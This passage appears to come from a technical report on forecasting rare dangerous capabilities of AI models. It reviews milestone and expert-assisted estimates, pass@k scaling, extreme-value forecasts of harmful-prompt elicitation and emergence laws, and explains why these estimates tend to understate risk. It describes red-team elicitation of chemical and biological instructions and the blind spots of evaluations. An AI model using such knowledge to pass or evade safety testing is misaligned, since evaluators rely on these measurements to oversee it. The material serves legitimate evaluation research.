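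Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo could complete often enough for direct measurement. The tasks involved running code, searching files and solving mathematical or logical problems. The researchers chose highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone, starting later milestones from points that the model had reached in earlier runs.

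When they counted a complete run as successful only if the model also submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order, only one task had a measured rate outside the method's 97.5% interval. They then counted every run with a correct final answer, which is what matters in practice, and seven of the ten measured rates fell outside the interval, all above it. Three of these misses are small enough to be sampling error in the 100 complete runs, but the other four are not.

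The models had found routes that the milestones left out. They could skip a step or do the steps in a different order, but the milestone method counts only one route. Højmark and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as tasks become more complex. For example, someone debugging a large program can often fix the errors in any order.

### Counting an expert's help

If the agent can't pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues measure how much help it needs. In their "expert best-of-N" method, the model produces N continuations at each step, and the testers rank them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there.

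Picking the continuation in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. To turn the help into a success rate, the testers multiply together a factor for each step:

P(task) ≈ the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all steps

The factor is 1/2 if the expert takes the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an infinite list, these factors add up to 1, so they form a valid prior for where a useful continuation will appear. An expert who has to look far down the list supplies more information, so the estimate is lower.

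The formula halves the estimate at each step even when the expert takes the first continuation every time. If a model would complete ten routine steps without any help, the formula gives it a success rate of 1 in 1,024. The correct adjustment would compare the model's own probability of choosing a continuation with the probability of choosing it under the expert's guidance. For a step where almost any continuation works, the adjustment should multiply the estimate by a factor close to 1.

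Højmark and colleagues tried this method on the same ten tasks, with 16 continuations per step and three guided runs per task. It underestimated the success rate on all ten, and its estimates had little correlation with the measured rates. Five of the tasks illustrate the errors of both methods:

| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert best-of-N | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% | 3% |
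| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 25% (33%) | 1.7% | 29% |
| Solve puzzles in a series of folders | 39% (48%) | 0.4% | 79% |
| Work out quantities of freon | 56% (65%) | 0.2% | 91% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% (97%) | 0.4% | 96% |

The last task has eight trivial steps, and multiplying eight factors of 1/2 gives 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. Højmark and colleagues left out guided runs in which the agent failed despite the help. Leaving them out should have raised the estimates, but the estimates were still too low.

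A different set of factors would not fully solve the problem. Adding trivial steps to an easy task can raise the expert's help to the same number of bits as on a hard task. The two tasks' success rates would still be far apart, so no formula could convert that number of bits into the right rate for both. The method can still show whether a model ever produces the right idea, but the final figure is not a usable estimate of how often the model would succeed alone.

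These experiments provide less evidence about very low rates, where developers most need the methods. Only one of the ten tasks, the program-modifying task, had a measured rate below 25%. The model completed it in 3 of 100 runs, a rate ten times the milestone method's upper limit. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be as low as 0.6%, still twice that limit.

### Learning about unsolved tasks from solved ones

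Developers usually test a model on many proxy tasks, and it often solves some of them. The spread of success rates on those tasks can help estimate the rates on tasks it never solved. Researchers summarise such results with pass@k, the chance that a model solves a task at least once in k attempts, averaged over a set of tasks.

For a single task with success rate p, the chance of failing all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. But across many tasks, the average share left unsolved often falls much more slowly, following a power law proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two patterns are compatible.

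After k attempts, a model has probably solved most of the tasks with success rates well above 1/k and few of those with rates well below it. The unsolved share therefore depends on how many tasks have rates close to zero. If the density of tasks near zero is C × p^(b − 1), the unsolved share after many attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^k × C p^(b − 1) dp ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for a given b. When b is 1, tasks are spread evenly over the lowest rates, and doubling the attempts halves the unsolved share. A smaller b means that more tasks crowd towards zero. At b = 0.34, it takes nearly eight times as many attempts to halve the unsolved share.

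Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in k appears if and only if success rates have this distribution near zero. They found the expected pattern when the Pythia family of language models attempted 128 mathematics problems, and when several leading models were prompted repeatedly with 159 harmful requests. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which answered every harmful request within the sampling budget. It had no cluster of nearly impossible requests, and the share it had not yet answered fell faster than a power law.

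This offers a way to choose the prior for a task with no successes. With a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) fitted to similar tasks, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts after n failures is about

1 − (n/(n + m))^b

If b is 0.34, a model that has failed 100 times has about a 21% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 attempts. The uniform prior gave 50% and the Jeffreys prior gave 29%. The 21% figure has an empirical basis if the unsolved task resembles the others.

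The value of 0.34 comes from *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of a small Llama model on 164 programming problems. They propose giving each problem one attempt per round until the model solves it. The remaining problems get harder each round, and they estimate b from how quickly successes become rarer. The number of unsolved problems divided by the number solved in the next round rises by 1/b each round. The first 15 rounds gave 0.34, the same value as the full pass@k curve. Both estimates used the same stored attempts, so the match supports the shortcut but doesn't test whether b would be the same for other tasks.

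### Better fits, and what they still assume

The simplest way to predict pass@k for a large k is to plot pass@k for small k on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies several statistical errors in this approach. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law that the straight line assumes may also not hold until k is larger. In the paper's tests, the fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

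Schaeffer and colleagues had instead grouped the success rates of individual tasks into bins and fitted a distribution to them. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method cut the relative error in b by about a factor of ten compared with the straight line. It could also match the straight line's accuracy using 100 to 10,000 times less computing time. But Kazdan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later found that the binned fit consistently underestimates pass@k when k is large.

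Their replacement fits a beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each task, which removes the need for bins. It also gives the next attempt to whichever task has the fewest successes so far, since the hardest tasks determine pass@k when k is large. They tested it on mathematics, programming and harmful-request datasets with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. They predicted pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000 from small samples of these attempts, and their predictions were closer to the full record than the older methods' were.

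The estimate still depends on the shape of the curve below about 1 in 10,000, the lowest success rate the researchers could check with 10,000 attempts per problem. A beta distribution also assumes that every task has some chance of success, which implies that the model will solve all of them given enough attempts. If the model can never solve some tasks, the forecast will be too high.

A record with no successes on any task causes the opposite problem, because the best-fitting beta distribution then puts all its weight at zero, which implies that the model will never succeed at anything. The method therefore needs at least a few successes on comparable tasks, so a developer whose model fails the entire test suite cannot use it.

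All these calculations also treat attempts as independent. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which the model reflects on its mistakes, repairs code after an error message or adapts an attack to earlier refusals. People trying to get a dangerous result from a model would do all of these.

### Extrapolating from the most promising prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses another difference in scale, between the few hundred prompts a developer might test before release and the billions users may send afterward. Even if every tested prompt fails, some come closer to success than others, and the developer can measure how close.

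The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour. When the behaviour is writing a specific sentence, they can calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive piece of text. This lets them measure probabilities far too small to find by sampling.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" converts each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that the prompt produces the behavior, into a score, −log(−log p), and keeps the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these scores should lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the highest score expected in a much larger set of prompts. The method assumes that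 the straight-line pattern already holds for the top scores in the test set and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

Suppose the best prompt in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of success, and the best in 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. The exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the trend is a straight line on a log-log plot, the exponent falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, to 4.5 and then about 3.4. The best prompt in 100,000 should then succeed about once in 2,400 tries, a much higher rate than that of any prompt in the test.

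For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with results from larger sets. Their baseline was a log-normal fit, which uses all the scores instead of only the highest. Converted from logarithms to multiples, the average errors were:

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal fit |
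|---|---|---|
| Success probability of the best prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a chosen success probability | 6-fold to 7-fold | 2,000-fold to 11,000-fold |
| Chance that at least one prompt succeeds (forecast from 1,000 prompts) | 20-fold | 300-fold |

For the best prompt, 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was 50-fold, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Its errors were much smaller when the model chose between two answers to questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although those probabilities were also larger.

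Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set and gave no intervals for their forecasts. They also did not study people who change their prompts in response to the model's answers. Their results may not apply to claims of inability, because most of the experiments measured how often models revealed information they had learned to withhold, and a model that lacks a skill may behave differently from one that refuses to use it. Long agent tasks also don't usually have one correct sentence whose probability testers can calculate. Testers would have to estimate each prompt's success rate by running the agent repeatedly, and would often still observe no successes.

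### Errors that favour an inability claim

Most of the documented errors make the estimate too low, which makes a dangerous model look safe. The milestone method misses alternative routes and common causes of success, expert best-of-N lowers the estimate for help the model didn't need, and both the binned fit and the log-normal fit give too little weight to rare successes. Some methods overestimate, which is the safer error. Beta fits can count impossible tasks as difficult ones, and the extreme-value forecasts for the best prompt were too high more often than too low, though they were still too low about a third of the time.

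None of the four methods corrects for a test that was weaker than real use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that evaluators may give models less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than users will. The methods try to account for extra attempts, but they can't account for better tools. The error can grow when testers multiply the success rates of separate steps. If better tools double an agent's success rate at each of four milestones, its chance of completing all four in one uninterrupted run rises sixteenfold.

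Developers can partly check a method for bias by running it on easier tasks where they can also measure the success rate directly, as Højmark and colleagues did. If its estimates are ten times too low on those tasks, a margin of less than tenfold on the dangerous task gives little assurance. The check can't show that the error stays the same at much lower success rates. The milestone method and expert best-of-N tend to underestimate, so they are more useful for rejecting an inability claim than for supporting one. If either gives an estimate above the acceptable level, the true rate is probably even higher, but an estimate below that level may only reflect the method's bias.

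## Forecasting the point at which a first success appears

A success rate for one model becomes a forecast once it is part of a trend. Suppose a developer can place a line of models on some scale x, such as the logarithm of training compute or a score for general capability. The simplest assumption is that every step along the scale multiplies the per-attempt success rate p by the same factor, so its logarithm rises in a straight line:

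ln p = a + bx

The intercept a sets how low the line starts, and the slope b sets how fast the rate grows. Together with n, the number of attempts each model gets, they determine when testers should expect a success.

### The first-success point and its chance spread

When p is small, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is about 1 − e^(−np), which reaches one half when np equals ln 2, or about 0.69. Putting p = (ln 2)/n into the line and solving for x gives the point at which a success becomes as likely as not:

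x₅₀ = (ln(ln 2/n) − a)/b

If today's model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and the rate rises tenfold each year, a test with 1,000 attempts will have about an even chance of recording at least one success after 1.8 years. A test with 10,000 attempts will reach the same chance a year sooner.

The result of the test stays uncertain for a long way on either side of x₅₀. The chance of at least one success is 5% when np is 0.051 and 95% when np is 3.0, which is 58 times as high. The logarithm of 58.4 is 4.07, so x has to advance by

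4.07/b

to get from one to the other. If p rises tenfold a year, b is ln 10, or 2.3, and the range is about 1.8 years. If p only doubles each year, the range is 5.9 years. This is the spread for a forecaster who knows a and b exactly, and extra attempts do not reduce it, because n is not in the formula. They bring the whole range forward without making it narrower.

Developers test a series of models, and any of them might produce the first success. If they test every six months and the annual rise is tenfold, the earlier tests make the even-chance point for the series about two months earlier. The spread is still 4.07/b, apart from rounding to the test dates.

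Individual models also lie above or below the trend line. If their true success rates typically differ from it by a factor of three, the standard deviation of the forecast for a single test increases by about a third. Better estimates of a and b do not remove this scatter either.

### Uncertainty in the fitted line

In practice the forecaster has to estimate a and b, so the first-success point is a ratio of two uncertain quantities, and small errors in the denominator can change it greatly. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) gives this kind of inverse prediction as a standard example of the problem. In inverse prediction, a researcher uses a fitted line to find the x at which y reaches a given value.

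The usual shortcut, called the Taylor or delta method, treats the ratio as if it responded to small errors in a straight line. It puts a symmetric margin around the best estimate and always gives a finite interval. Fieller's method, which dates from 1940, avoids the approximation. The forecaster takes each candidate x and checks whether the fitted line at that point is compatible with the target value y₀ = ln(ln 2/n). The interval contains every x for which

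(a + bx − y₀)² ≤ t² (V_a + 2xV_ab + x²V_b)

Here a and b are the estimates, V_a and V_b their variances, V_ab their covariance, and t is about 1.96 for 95% confidence in a large sample. When x is very large, the left side is roughly b²x² and the right side is roughly t²V_bx². If b is more than t standard errors from zero, the left side eventually exceeds the right and the interval ends. Otherwise, the inequality holds for arbitrarily large x, and the data do not rule out a first success arbitrarily late.

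For example, a developer samples two models, released a year apart, until each has produced the same number of successes. The estimated rates are 1 in 3,200 for the older model and 1 in 320 for the newer one. The best estimate is then that a routine test with ten attempts will become as likely as not to show a success 1.3 years after the newer model's release. The standard error of ln p is about one divided by the square root of the number of successes, which gives these 95% intervals, in years after that release:

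| Successes from each model | Delta method | Fieller's method |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.9 to 1.7 | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.5 to 2.2 | 0.8 to 2.7 |
| 2 | −0.3 to 3.0 | 0.4 to 11.9 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.6 | 0.3 to no upper limit |

The normal approximation behind both columns is rough when there are only one or two successes, but the pattern is right. The methods agree when there is plenty of data, but with little data the delta method still gives a latest date of three or four years, even though the slope is too uncertain to support any latest date.

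*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) distinguishes three outcomes: a bounded interval, a set that excludes only a middle range, and a set that excludes nothing. The bottom row is the second case. Its set includes every date after 0.3 years and, technically, dates more than nine years in the past, which correspond to a falling success rate.

An infinite interval from Fieller's method reflects the data, not a defect in the method. Franz describes a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that any method unable to produce unbounded intervals for a ratio can have coverage arbitrarily far from its stated coverage. The theorem also applies to a forecaster who uses Fieller's method but publishes only the finite intervals.

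These intervals are for x₅₀, a fixed quantity. A prediction interval for the first success must also include the spread due to chance. With eight successes per model, the uncertainty in the fit has a standard deviation of about 0.4 years and chance contributes about 0.6. Because the variances add, the combined standard deviation is about 0.7 years. A more general way to combine the two sources of uncertainty is to draw many plausible pairs of a and b, simulate the tests for each pair, and record when the first success occurs. Some draws may have a slope of zero or below, in which case the success might never come. With one success per model, about 5% of draws would have such a slope, and the forecaster should report that share instead of discarding those draws.

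### Why zeros alone cannot supply a slope

A developer making an inability argument may have no successes from any model. The probability of such a record is approximately

exp(−n Σ e^(a + bx))

where the sum runs over the models tested. Whatever the value of b, a low enough a makes this as close to 1 as desired. The zeros therefore fit every slope equally well.

Suppose three successive models each fail 100 attempts, and consider three possible histories in which the latest model has the same success rate, 1 in 10,000:

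| Growth in p per model | Chance of 300 failures | Chance that the next model succeeds at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 1% |
| Tenfold | 98.9% | 10% |
| Thousandfold | 99.0% | Over 99.9% |

The record of zeros is almost equally likely under all three growth rates, yet the forecasts range from near-certain failure to near-certain success. If anything, the zeros are slightly more likely under the steepest growth, because the earlier models would then have been even less capable.

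Taking b from another task solves only part of the problem, because a record of no successes limits how high the current rate can be but not how low. If the next model's rate will be ten times the current one's, then by the rule of three it could be as high as 30/n after the current model has made n attempts without a success. To keep the next model's chance of succeeding in m attempts below 5%, 30m/n must be no more than 0.051. The current model must therefore fail about 585 times without a success for every attempt the next one will get, or 58,500 times for a test of 100 attempts. A developer with an ordinary test record needs other evidence of how close a model is to succeeding. Researchers have tried fine-tuning, much larger samples, continuous scores and results on related benchmarks.

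### Fine-tuning: the emergence law

A model that fails when testers merely prompt it may succeed after fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to forecast when larger models would succeed without such training. Their scale x was pretraining loss, L, the model's average error in predicting text, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Lower loss means a better model. They described performance with a flat line that bends upward at an elbow, E:

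performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score before the elbow, which may be zero or the level of guessing, and A is the slope after it. Fine-tuning moved the elbow towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. Snell and colleagues modelled this shift with an "emergence law":

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples. They fitted all the parameters together, giving more weight to runs with little fine-tuning data. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, to estimate where the elbow would be for a model without fine-tuning.

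To express the uncertainty, they started from a uniform prior over the law's parameters and drew 100,000 samples from the posterior, the distribution of parameter values that remain plausible given the data. Each sample implies an elbow, so the samples together give a probability distribution for the point of emergence. These distributions generally had a sharp peak near the true point and a moderate tail towards later emergence.

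They tested the law on the OpenLLaMA models and four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). They fitted it to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the forecasts with the elbow they found after including models with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a forecast as successful if its best estimate was within 0.1 nats of that elbow, and all four were. They then removed the stronger 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to see how early the method still worked:

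| Benchmark | Furthest successful forecast, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

These are the earliest successful forecasts, and on GSM8K a failed forecast lay between two successful ones. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with the 1,000-fold extrapolation OpenAI reported for GPT-4, which was for tasks on which smaller models already scored above the floor.

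Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check, for a harder set of programming problems called APPS. LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning all three on parts of the training data, the researchers forecast that emergence would most likely come at about 325 billion parameters, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 250 to 500 billion.

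The elbow was about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, which corresponds to 4.6 times as many parameters. At that rate, a forecast could be off by a factor of about 2.8 in parameter count, in either direction, and still meet the 0.1-nat success criterion. Loss falls faster with size in smaller models, so the criterion probably allowed a smaller error in the OpenLLaMA tests. Even so, it is generous for a method that forecasts only two to four times ahead.

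A first success can come well before the elbow in average accuracy. At a success rate of 0.16%, one attempt at each of 1,000 problems has about an 80% chance of producing at least one correct solution. By that standard the 70-billion-parameter model had already succeeded, although the forecast put emergence at a model more than four times its size. An inability claim that relied on the elbow could therefore stay in force long after models had started to succeed. If attackers can fine-tune the model, the relevant point is when the fine-tuned version succeeds, and testers can measure that without the emergence law.

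Almost all the information used to fit the law comes from the fine-tuned models. Snell and colleagues added an optional term to include the near-chance scores of models they had only prompted, but this made little difference. They also acknowledged that fine-tuning on one task may be less effective for agents that must combine many skills.

Later evidence has weakened the case for using pretraining loss as the scale. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues adapted Llama 2 7B to Basque, Arabic and Indonesian. Training on the new language alone gave almost the same loss in that language as training on a mixture with 20% English, but accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. In Basque, only the model trained on the mixture improved suddenly. Two models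 with the same loss can therefore differ in how close they are to a first success.

### Very large samples from small models

Another approach is to keep sampling until the model succeeds. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a version called PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. For each test question, they sampled answers until r were correct and estimated the success rate as r/K, where K was the number of samples. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 samples if there was still no success. With so few successes, the estimate for a single question is very imprecise, but the average over many questions is usable.

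They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. On tasks where conventional scoring gave small models zero, PassUntil found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 that rose steadily with size. Their "task scaling law" fitted these rates with a curve:

p = exp(−c N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters. They used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rates of the 2.4-billion one:

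| Task (model series) | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, programming (1) | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval (2) | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives only the 0.05% figure, the best of the four. These forecasts came from fitting a separate curve to each question, using the model's loss to help with questions it almost never solved. Fitting a single curve to each dataset gave errors of 9% to 21%. The extrapolation was also short. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and, since training data grew in proportion, about 2.6 times the compute.

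Under Hu and colleagues' task scaling law, plotting ln p against ln N gives a curve. Its slope is α × (−ln p), which falls as the success rate rises. Suppose one model succeeds 1 time in a million and another, ten times larger, succeeds 1 time in 100,000. For a test with 1,000 attempts, a straight line through these two points puts the first-success point at a model 69 times larger than the second, while the curve puts it at one about 330 times larger. Both fit the two measured points, so the data are not enough to tell which is right.

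On five of eight tests that required learning unusual patterns from examples, success rates rose faster than the law predicted, which is the more dangerous direction of error. Hu and colleagues called this "accelerated emergence". They proved that a task with several reasoning steps would show the opposite pattern if each step followed the law, because the hardest step eventually holds back the whole task. They tentatively suggested that a model can contain several mechanisms for the same task and that a faster-growing one takes over at larger sizes. If so, a curve fitted to small models would describe a mechanism that stops mattering in larger ones. They fitted the accelerated curves after the fact and did not claim they could forecast them.

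On the other three tests, one or two of the smallest models still had no successes after 100,000 samples, so even this method can give a measured success rate of zero. It also works only where guessing almost never succeeds and attempts take little compute.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) extended the same kind of curve to larger models, with up to 17 billion parameters. It fitted −log(accuracy) as a power law in training compute. Its forecasts for runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit had an average error of two percentage points over twelve benchmarks. But the method does not solve the problem of forecasting from scores near the floor. The fit excluded any run that scored less than five points above chance, because low scores were too noisy, and an error of two percentage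 points is 20 times the success rate of a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

### Continuous scores

A continuous score, such as the probability a model gives to a correct answer, can register progress that a count of successes misses.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared laws for predicting pass@k (success within k attempts). One law used training compute, and another used this kind of score, the probability the model gave to a written reference solution. They studied eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems.

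The fitted parameters of the compute law stabilized only when the data included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. Those of the reference-solution law were stable even with models that used up to 100,000 times less compute. However, the two laws predicted the largest model's results about equally well, so this stability may not extend a forecast much further. The reference-solution law was slightly worse when k was large, which is the relevant case for a rare success.

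The stable law only converts a model's score on the reference solution into a success rate, so someone must still forecast that score for a model that does not yet exist. Krajewski and colleagues argue that errors accumulate in two-stage forecasts like this, and found that predicting accuracy directly from compute extrapolated better.

Researchers disagree most about whether continuous scores rise smoothly. An influential 2023 paper argued that sudden capabilities are mostly an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, and that the underlying probabilities improve gradually. But Snell and colleagues found an elbow in the curve on MMLU and CommonsenseQA even when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer. Hu and colleagues raised a more practical objection, that a loss of 1.0 does not translate directly into any particular accuracy, so testers still have to measure some successes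 to relate the two.

### Correlated benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this pattern to build a scale from public test results without training any models. They looked for a few underlying dimensions that explained the standard benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. Three dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general capability, accounted for nearly 80%.

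A model's position on these dimensions, S, then predicts its success on a harder task through an S-shaped logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(α + β·S)))

When p is small, this is almost exactly ln p = α + β·S, which is the straight line from the start of this section with the capability score S as x. Within each family, S rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, so a forecaster can fit a single curve to models from all of them.

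Ruan and colleagues fitted curves for four tasks on which models are known to improve suddenly, including unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction. For the non-arithmetic tasks, they used 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and tested the forecasts on 30 larger ones. For arithmetic, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level because too many of the smaller models were already nearly perfect. The forecasts were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas still predicted performance well.

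S is a much better x for forecasting a first success, because a developer can measure it precisely even for a model that scores zero on the dangerous task. But the developer still has to estimate β from models that sometimes succeed at that task. Ruan and colleagues forecast the rise using models "whose performance is only slightly above random". If every model scores zero, β is as undetermined as b. The developer could assume that β is the same as for an easier task of the same type, but cannot test that assumption with the zeros.

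In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that Ruan and colleagues' approach fits poorly and predicts weakly because it uses too many separate coefficients. Cai, Cui and colleagues instead give each model family a hidden level of ability and assume that the effect of size and training data on a given skill is the same in every family. Their method also accounts for guessing on multiple-choice tests and produces prediction intervals for models that nobody has evaluated, which Ruan and colleagues' curves lacked.

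That is progress for ordinary benchmarks, but scores of exactly zero remain difficult. Cai and colleagues model each score with a beta distribution, whose density at zero is normally either zero or infinite. A column of zeros would therefore need separate treatment, such as a model of the number of successes and attempts.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends the idea of a shared scale by placing models that took different tests on a single measure of capability. This makes x comparable over a much wider range, so a forecaster can keep using it when a benchmark becomes too easy. To turn a point on that scale into a date, the forecaster must assume a rate of progress, and the paper warns that its simple projection ignores whatever is driving the trend.

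### Chance in the training run

All these methods assume that each value of x corresponds to a single success rate. Recent experiments suggest that two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ completely because of the random numbers used to start training.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on arithmetic and counting tasks, changing only the random seed among models of the same size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. The share in the successful group rose gradually with model size, though a single run at each size could make the improvement look sudden.

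They found the same pattern when they retrained the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times, resetting part of it each time. With one mixture of training data, some copies scored near zero on MMLU because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at or above chance. Using a continuous score did not merge the two groups into a smooth trend.

The timing also varies in full language-model training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, up to 410 million parameters. Simple skills such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different points in different runs, and some of the smallest models never acquired them. Larger models learned these skills more reliably and, on average, earlier. Just before the jump, the probability of the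 correct answer was still very small, so even a continuous score gave little warning.

Variation between training runs adds uncertainty that more test attempts cannot reduce. If 30% of training runs at the next scale would acquire a skill, the developer's next model has a 30% chance of acquiring it, whether testers make a hundred attempts or a million. If three developers each train one such model independently, the chance that at least one acquires the skill is 66%. Frontier developers can rarely afford to repeat a full training run, so they have no direct way to estimate the probability for a single run.

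Examining a model's internal components may help where external scores do not. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small transformers to copy patterns from earlier in a text. A component that attends to the previous word always formed before the copying skill appeared. When it formed predicted when the skill would appear in that run, with a median warning of 975 training steps. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it in new settings, where its intervals contained the true time in 19 of 20 runs.

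The rule also gave false alarms. In an artificial language where attending to the previous word was useful in itself, the component formed in all ten runs that Howe had designed to prevent the copying skill from developing. Waiting for an early change in behaviour as well as the component removed those false alarms. The length of the warning also changed with the training settings, so Howe replaced the fixed 975 steps with a proportion. The component forms after about 84% of the time the skill takes to appear.

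Howe's method forecasts an event later in the same training run, so it could tell a developer when to pause and test. It can't predict what the next generation of models will do, and it works only for capabilities whose precursors researchers already know. Howe claims no more than this and limits the results to small models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers cannot yet determine whether new prediction methods will make sudden jumps in capability easier to forecast, and they still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

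## How wide the intervals are and how often they hold

An interval accounts only for the sources of error included in its calculation. In published estimates of AI capability, these are usually the selection of tasks and chance variation between attempts. Most intervals leave out the choice of curve, the randomness of training, changes in training methods, and differences between test tasks and real work.

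A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR staff and outside statisticians have since examined its intervals more closely than those of any other measure discussed here.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

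Until November 2026, METR used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took people between a second and about 30 hours. It paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and took the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Each AI model then made several attempts at every task, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results:

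p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the time horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 50%, the bracket equals 1 and t is simply h. At 80%, the bracket is 1/4, which gives a shorter task.

An inability claim concerns success rates far below 50%, where the formula is least reliable. METR's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 12 hours at 50% and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, so β was about 0.6. The formula then gives a 1% horizon of about 27,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work, although no task in the suite took longer than 30 hours.

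Small changes at the easy end of the suite can move that figure greatly. In a sensitivity analysis from March 2026, METR counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's results strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Those numbers imply a 1% horizon of only about 1,000 hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten its slope, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks.

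METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band, with far fewer than 1% of those tasks faulty. By the rule of three, measuring a 1% horizon directly would take about as many tasks.

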